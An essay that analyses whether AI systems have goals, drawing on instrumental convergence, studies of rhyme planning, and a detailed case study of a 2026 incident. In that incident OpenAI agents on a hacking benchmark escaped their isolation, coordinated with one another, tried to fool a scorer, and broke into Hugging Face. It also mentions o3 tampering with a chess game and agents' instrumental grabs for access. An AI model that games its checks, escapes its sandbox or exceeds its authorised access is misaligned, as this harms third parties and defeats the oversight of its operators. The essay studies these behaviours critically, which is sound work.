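*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and uses "desire" in the thin sense. It calls a desire productive if it can direct behaviour in many different situations. AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a board into a winning position is not very productive. If it instead desired to win matches, and had suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. The paper argues that a narrow desire can produce only narrower ones, as the desire for a winning position produces the desire to move a particular pawn. It concludes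 that a specialised system can't become a general agent just by getting better at its job.

This may be the best argument for thinking that one function means one goal. But it depends on how far-reaching the goal is, and a single function can come with a very far-reaching one. The paper's own example is Iron Ore AI, whose only job is to produce pig iron from iron ore. As it becomes more intelligent, it learns that a lot of ore lies under towns and that people resent being moved, and it starts planning to stop them from interfering. The paper considers it unlikely that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, but leaves a full defence of that claim for elsewhere. It also accepts that a programmer or natural selection can give a system broader desires from outside. Further training could presumably do the same.

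### Loosening one limit at a time

Suppose somebody connects the chess engine to the internet but changes nothing else. Very little happens, because the engine still considers and produces only chess moves. If a prankster wired a particular pawn move to a factory valve, the engine would sometimes open the valve without trying to.

A chess engine that can only output moves might still choose different ones if its model of the world were larger. Suppose its search also predicts how the people in the room will react. Against a player who panics under attack, it could choose an unsound attack over a better quiet move. If the operator tends to end the session when the engine is far ahead, and unfinished games count for nothing, the engine would do best to prevent this by keeping the game close until it could force checkmate.

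The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed using this limit for safety. In a comment on Rohin Shah's essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Byrnes describes an AI that answers questions from its knowledge of the world but never models the effects of its own answers. Byrnes argues that such a system could never be deceptive or manipulative, because both require predicting how an answer will affect its reader. Byrnes says that how to build one is an open question. Such a system could still mislead people by giving a wrong answer.

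If developers change only the architecture, replacing the handwritten evaluation with a trained network as in AlphaZero, nobody decides what a bishop is worth, and the engine could misgeneralise as the coin runner did. But any goal it learned would still be about chess positions.

OpenAI's o3, which usually tampered with the game when Palisade Research told it to beat Stockfish, had none of the engine's three limits. It could run commands on the computer, it had learned about files and programs as well as chess, and it wasn't restricted to legal moves. Both machines had the job of winning at chess, so their purpose can't explain why only o3 could try to win by editing a file.

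Makers can choose to keep some of these limits. Shah argues that nothing about intelligence requires a system to search through actions and rate their consequences. One alternative is a system that takes instructions in ordinary language and interprets them with common sense, so it doesn't stop people from giving it a new goal. Another is a set of separate services, such as a planner that works only on what can be done within an hour. But Shah thought superintelligent systems would probably be goal-directed by default, because goal-directed systems are economically efficient.

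Grace (2021) develops this last point. She accepts that an intelligent system without goals is logically possible, but says that arguments for coherent preferences matter because they create incentives. A system with conflicting preferences may have reason to reform them, and designers and selection procedures favour whatever succeeds. The same pressure works against the other limits. A company that wants an AI agent to do its accounts has to give it access to them, and an agent that knows nothing about suppliers or tax offices won't be much use.

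### One final goal and many means

A system with only one final goal can still pursue many other goals as means to it. Suppose a company tells an agent to update the prices on its website by morning, but the agent has no permission to edit the database. Getting access becomes an instrumental goal. The agent might ask for permission, or it might use a password left in a file. If the update will take until four and a technician plans to restart the machine at three, keeping the machine running is useful too. The company's instruction doesn't mention getting access or keeping the machine running.

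Fourie explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be the case if some end is to be achieved. A bed, for example, has to be stable and roughly horizontal. Wood has no tendency towards being slept on, so these requirements come from the end the carpenter imposed. Similarly, people may impose an end on an AI system without noticing what else that end requires, given where and for how long the system will pursue it.

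On Fourie's account, artifacts are especially prone to unintended behaviour because they have no inner principle holding them to their makers' intended function and because people impose ends on them at several levels. If training rewards long-range planning and the deployed system then has to work with scarce resources, acquiring resources can become necessary even though nobody at either stage asked for it. Fourie adds that some unintended behaviour comes from coincidence. In Aristotle's example, a man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money. A training set, a user's request and a fault in the network can combine in the same unplanned way.

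The account explains well why a machine with only imposed ends can still have instrumental goals. But it describes what an end requires, and a system may do nothing to meet that requirement. A wobbly bed doesn't steady itself, and a chess engine takes no steps to secure the electricity it needs to win. A requirement becomes a goal only if the system can find out about it or training has given the system a habit of meeting it. The limits on the chess engine therefore matter here too.

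Fourie's practical advice follows the same lines, which is to restrict what a system can do and shorten the period over which it plans. A little arithmetic shows how much the period can matter. Suppose that Dennett's survival robot has a 1% chance of being wrecked in any year, and that a store of spare parts would cut this to 0.1%. For a one-year mission, the parts raise the chance of success from 0.99 to 0.999, and collecting them may not be worth the trouble. For a mission of 400 years, the figures are

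without spare parts: 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

with spare parts: 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

The robot's function is to protect the sleeper in both cases, but it has a strong reason to gather parts, perhaps from other people's robots, only on the long mission.

### How far the argument generalises

Bostrom made a much broader claim, which he called instrumental convergence. He argued that certain means are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. Even an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of π could use any number of computers, and might regard people as a threat or as raw material.

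In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that this conflates two claims. Gallow grants that many things would be useful to have but denies that it is therefore rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve various ends, but Gallow isn't going to try to become one, because trying would take a lot of time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to acquire advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

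Gallow then tests the second claim with decision theory. Sia is a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about, so we treat them as drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia has n options, an option is convergent, in a weak sense, if the chance that she picks it is greater than 1/n. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. But when Gallow calculates the probabilities, Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, and concludes that the results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

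The third bias may favor survival more than it seems to, because an agent that has been switched off usually has no choices left. Gallow says that keeping choices open is different from seeking survival or power, though they can overlap in particular decisions. The assumption of random desires is easier to question. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow defended it as the most natural way to interpret Bostrom and asked critics which probabilities they would use instead. One answer is that developers train systems on the tasks customers want done rather than drawing goals at random, and access and time help with many of those tasks. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, which would give the function argument some support.

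Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality about means doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has. This seems right about the agent once it has dropped the goal. But an agent deciding whether to let somebody rewrite its goal still has that goal when it decides, so Bostrom's reasoning about the paper-clip maker can still apply.

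The most sweeping criticism is *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026), an essay posted on LessWrong in October. Arepo compares instrumental convergence to other broad predictions that people made before they had any evidence, most of which failed. Arepo also finds the definition so murky that the idea may never have predicted anything definite, and says that on the best available reading it is a poor model of how AI behaves. The summary is milder than the title, as Arepo only suspects there that the definition can't be fixed. Arepo disclaims expertise and calls the essay a work in progress.

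The charge of murkiness has some force, particularly where the thesis relies on the word "power". Gallow points out that if power means the ability to achieve your ends at no cost, then it is useful by definition, but so are free birthday candles. Gallow's paper is also evidence that the thesis can be made precise, and that a precise version is partly true and less alarming. I put more weight on particular cases than on the general thesis, whether vague or precise. We can work out whether a password would help an agent finish a price list by morning without a theory of all possible minds, and one such case is enough to raise a problem for the function argument.

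### "It only predicts the next word"

People often apply a version of the function argument to language models. They say that because developers train these models to predict the next word of a text, the models only predict words, and so can't be aiming at anything.

This confuses the training task with the process that a model learns for performing it. The task determines which outputs score well, but not how the network produces them. In the discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's work on this subject gives a small example. A model is asked what to call a person who studies the stars, and it answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" rather than "A", it must have worked out that the next word begins with a vowel. Scoring a model only on the next word therefore rewards it for looking at least one word further ahead.

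In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for longer plans in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced its internal activity using features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word and found a rhyme only at the end of the line.

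An active feature might not affect the output, so the researchers tested this by changing features directly. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" and changed the words before it, dropping the comparison with an animal. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, often restructuring the whole line to fit. In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention had an effect only when it was made at the line break.

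TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the finding as evidence against the view that these models are just sophisticated autocomplete. But the evidence was modest. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the work, because the company keeps the model private.

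Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore tried a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme and subtracted the average for another rhyme. Then they magnified the difference slightly and added it at a single point near the end of a new first line. Without steering, one model followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

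This alone could mean that the researchers had changed the model's record of the first line, and that the model used that record only when choosing the rhyme. A second test makes that less likely. Maar and colleagues took the second lines that each model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model fill in the word again. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, so the earlier words in the line must already have been leading towards it.

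Other work suggests the plans are short. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied models with up to 14 billion weights and found that planning increased with size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that a model can clearly contain information that would fit a plan without its output depending on that information.

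The premise about training is out of date for today's chatbots and agents, since developers go on to train them on other tasks. Maar and colleagues found that versions later trained to follow instructions generally planned their rhymes better than versions without that training. The models still produce one token at a time, but that describes how they act, not what their goal is, just as a chess engine outputs one move at a time while trying to win.

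Planning a rhyme is weak evidence of wanting, even in the thin sense. A goal in that sense should keep guiding a system when circumstances change, but these plans last for only one line. A researcher can also usually replace "rabbit" with "green" and get a line that leads to "green", even if it spoils the rhyme. The experiments refute the argument that a system trained to predict the next word can't be working towards anything later, but they don't show a goal that outlasts the poem. They also have no bearing on whether the model cares how the poem turns out, since a chess engine looks much further ahead and hardly anybody thinks it minds losing.

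## A test case: the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026

The plans that researchers have found in language models writing rhymes cover one line, but in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked towards an outcome for several days. In the process they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. Commentators disagree about whether the agents were doing what their makers built them to do, and the record is detailed enough to test some of the answers.

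### What the agents were after

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions said that any other method would count as a failure. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken that way, so the task was impossible for many of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI started. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another and from the internet.

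Three outside researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

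Within hours of making contact, the agents could produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find data showing how the scorer worked.

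OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An agent could have passed by handing in the flag it already had.

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning 100 agents wrote around the time they joined the attack, in the hour when most agents were joining. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
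| A solution to the exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting and the researchers had no time to check it carefully. They also found that Sol often took on the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. But the agents' messages to one another support the same conclusion, since most of their activity in the day or so before the attack concerned ways of fooling the scorer.

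Early reports gave a simpler motive. The Decoder wrote in July that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still emphasizes the search for solutions more than the outside researchers do. Wijk and colleagues concede that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

### "Exactly as they were designed to"

Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National published an editorial titled *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026). It presents the attack as an example of systems "behaving exactly as they were designed to – by us".

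The agents' persistence, teamwork, hacking and cheating can all be traced to something OpenAI did. The exercises required hacking. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's technical report describes the main model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", and lists collaboration between agents among the skills the company also trained it for. Training had unintentionally rewarded cheating too. In one case OpenAI found, an agent that was supposed to re-create a piece of software obtained the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward. OpenAI's monitoring shows that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

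The editorial is right if "designed" means produced by the design process, but wrong if it means intended. OpenAI had told the models to hack but not "to leave the building", as KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, put it. A third sense of "designed" comes from the selection account of function, on which a trait's function is whatever effect led training to keep it. By that standard, cheating may have become one of the model's functions, even though OpenAI was trying to get rid of it.

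Free will requires much more than a want in the thin sense, so someone can agree with the headline that AI has no free will and still think the agents were steering towards something.

If the editorial's view is a claim about causes, it predicts that agents trained in the same way will attack other systems again when they have an impossible exercise and plenty of time, and that agents trained to report a broken exercise and stop will not. The first prediction has some support. Of the benchmark's 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. If OpenAI stopped rewarding persistence and cheating and the break-ins continued at the same rate, that would count against the view. A defender could reply that some other part of the training must be responsible, but after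 enough such replies "as designed" would mean only that the behaviour had causes, which nobody disputes.

### An objective nobody intended

OpenAI describes the incident differently, saying that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". It judges the actions by what the makers intended, and in its description the agents' wants are goals in the thin sense.

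The agents often noted that what they were doing differed from their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems. Another wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Some agents refused to take part, but over 90% of those active in the message exchange while the attack was growing joined in.

The agents' false belief about the scorer explains conduct that would otherwise look pointless, since they had the flag and the real scorer would have accepted it. The attack was an instrumental goal, and at least one agent treated it that way. This agent, which had coordinated much of the work on fooling the scorer, assigned others to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the exercises. When they found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack.

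But "they wanted to pass" covers several possible goals, which would lead to different behaviour if somebody changed the test:

| If the agent's goal was | and it learned that the scorer checks only the flag | and it learned that its own result wouldn't count |
|---|---|---|
| To pass its own exercise | It would hand in the flag and stop | It would stop |
| To help all the agents pass | It would tell the others, then stop | It would go on helping |
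| To gain access to other systems | It would carry on | It would carry on |

The outside researchers couldn't run tests like these because they had no access to the main model, which OpenAI said was closed to its own researchers too. But the record contains something close to the last column. Agents that had seen the flag believed the scorer would now fail them whatever they did. Some looked for a way to erase the evidence, which suggests they were still trying to pass. Others took part in experiments that could end their own run but from which the rest might learn something about the scorer. One of these agents, which still had a very large budget for further work, hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

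So the agents probably didn't all have the same goal, even though most were copies of one model. A sceptic could say that many had no settled goal at all. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and 44 of the 100 were partly exploring to see what might turn up. An agent that reads hundreds of messages about an attack and joins in may be following a habit of cooperating. If agents in a changed test kept attacking regardless of what they believed about the scorer, and with no consistent result, that would be evidence against explaining the attack by the scorer. I think the scorer explains the overall direction of the effort much better than it explains why any particular agent joined.

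OpenAI later ran one test under changed conditions, measuring how often models attacked surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get. This is evidence against a drive that overrides everything else. It doesn't show which of the first two readings is right, because the instructions are part of the design, and an instruction can override a goal in the thin sense.

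### Stories about drives

A third view comes from an essay by Amanda Gefter that Quanta Magazine published in April 2026, three months before the break-in. Gefter argues that our tales of AI that wants to survive and manipulate people "say more about us than they do about language models". The essay begins with a story that Harari has told on television and in print, in which GPT-4 hires a person to solve a visual puzzle for it and pretends to have poor eyesight. Citing the experiment's transcripts, Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading".

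The July incident offers many examples for this view. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the messages. Agents called themselves a collective, volunteered for "sacrifice" and asked one another to accept "permadeath", a word from video games. They learned this vocabulary from human writing. Reading it as a report of fear or loyalty assumes that the agents want things in the thick sense, which nothing in the record establishes.

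Design matters less on this reading, except that people designed the models to produce text that sounds like a person. On one version, the agents were in effect continuing a story about a swarm of rebellious machines, so agents that never saw such language should behave much better. Researchers could test this by rewriting every message in the style of a dull technical log. If the agents went after the scorer just as persistently, the story would not be what drove them. The reading has a limit whatever the result, because Hugging Face had to shut the intruders out of its servers however anyone described them.

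Cheung's October 2026 post, *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, tries to keep the word "want" by defining it through behaviour. It takes its definition of an AI's wants from the mathematician Timothy Gowers: "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". People already speak this way when they hear scratching at the door and say that the cat wants to come in. Cheung recommends a weak comparison between AI and people, used to predict what an AI will do, and warns against assuming that it resembles them in every respect. That assumption can lead someone to reason that no human would go to such lengths over a silly test, so an AI won't either, or that an AI isn't human, so it can't want anything. The July break-in would have surprised anyone who reasoned in either way.

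On this approach, it doesn't matter whether anyone designed the agents' aims. A forecaster predicts what the agents will do from their likely aims and their beliefs, and so should expect them to attack less if they learn how the scorer really works. The approach would fail if these forecasts were no better than ones based only on the agents' past habits.

Cheung also concludes too quickly that a model trained on a reward wants the reward. These agents worked hard to satisfy a check that didn't exist, so they were acting on their own idea of the test.

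Gowers considers the incident, with others like it, proof beyond reasonable doubt that AI can have wants of the kind people were worried about. As Cheung summarises it, Gowers breaks the risk of human extinction into three parts:

P(doom) = P(A | K, W) × P(K | W) × P(W)

Let W be the claim that AI has wants, K the claim that it wants us dead, and A the claim that it has the power to kill us. Gowers puts P(W) at practically 1. The July incident is good evidence for W in the thin sense, but it gives little reason to raise P(K | W), the probability that AI wants us dead if it has wants. The agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, and when one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a real person. But none of them tried to warn anyone about the attack.

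### Who answers for the break-in

The words "by us" in The National's summary of its editorial suggest that one reason to say the agents behaved as designed is to keep people responsible. The worry is that OpenAI could blame the agents if they had an objective of their own. Popa would reply that the goal still belongs to the designers, and Shea that it came from outside the agents. But the law can hold a company responsible without settling whose goal it was.

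Deborah DeMott, who drafted the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, calls an AI agent "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user" in a forthcoming article that Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control, and who can be made to pay for losses. Software is not a person and has no money. DeMott thinks some parts of agency law might still help, for instance when a company lets customers believe that a program has authority to act for it. Mik doubts this is necessary, because whoever uses a tool can be liable for it anyway.

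Calling the agents legal agents could also mean, oddly, that OpenAI is treated as knowing what they knew before it found out for itself. The law often treats an employer as knowing what its agents know, if the facts matter to their duties. Hundreds of AI agents knew about the attack on 11 July, but OpenAI connected it to its own tests only on 20 July. Mik objects that the "knowledge" in a neural network's weights is hard to extract. That is true in general, but these agents had written down what they knew.

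In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay are willing to speak of a machine's intent. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on what went on in somebody's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said he had been joking, but the court held him to it because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore propose that courts sometimes treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and attribute it to identifiable people or companies. Unlike DeMott, they would use agency law to do this, but they too reject legal personhood for AI. Both proposals place responsibility on whoever built or deployed the system.

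Fifteen American states have jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI and say that the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office has announced a subpoena over what it calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

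These complaints concern OpenAI's precautions. A court could decide whether the company should have foreseen the attack and done more to prevent it without a theory of what the agents wanted. Some facts in OpenAI's own account support the states. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July, agent activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests within days. The company monitored the written reasoning of many other models but not of these agents. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In OpenAI's favour, the agents used previously unknown weaknesses in other companies' software, and the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the message exchange meant. Foreseeability doesn't usually require predicting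 exactly how a harm will happen, though, and it was well known by then that other AI models often cheated on tests.

The makers can be held responsible on every reading. If the agents behaved as designed, OpenAI designed them. If they pursued something nobody intended, OpenAI is like a zoo whose tiger escapes. The zoo is liable even though the tiger has its own goals and nobody at the zoo wanted it to get out. If talk of drives is only a story, then only people can be held responsible. And if Cheung is right that an agent's wants help us predict what it will do, a company that ignores them has less excuse for being surprised.

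How we interpret the agents' motives can still affect how much blame a court assigns, since intending an attack is worse than failing to prevent one, but it matters more for preventing another attack. OpenAI says it is now rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which should help most if the agents were trying to pass the task. It says it is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which should help most if the agents were mainly following one another.
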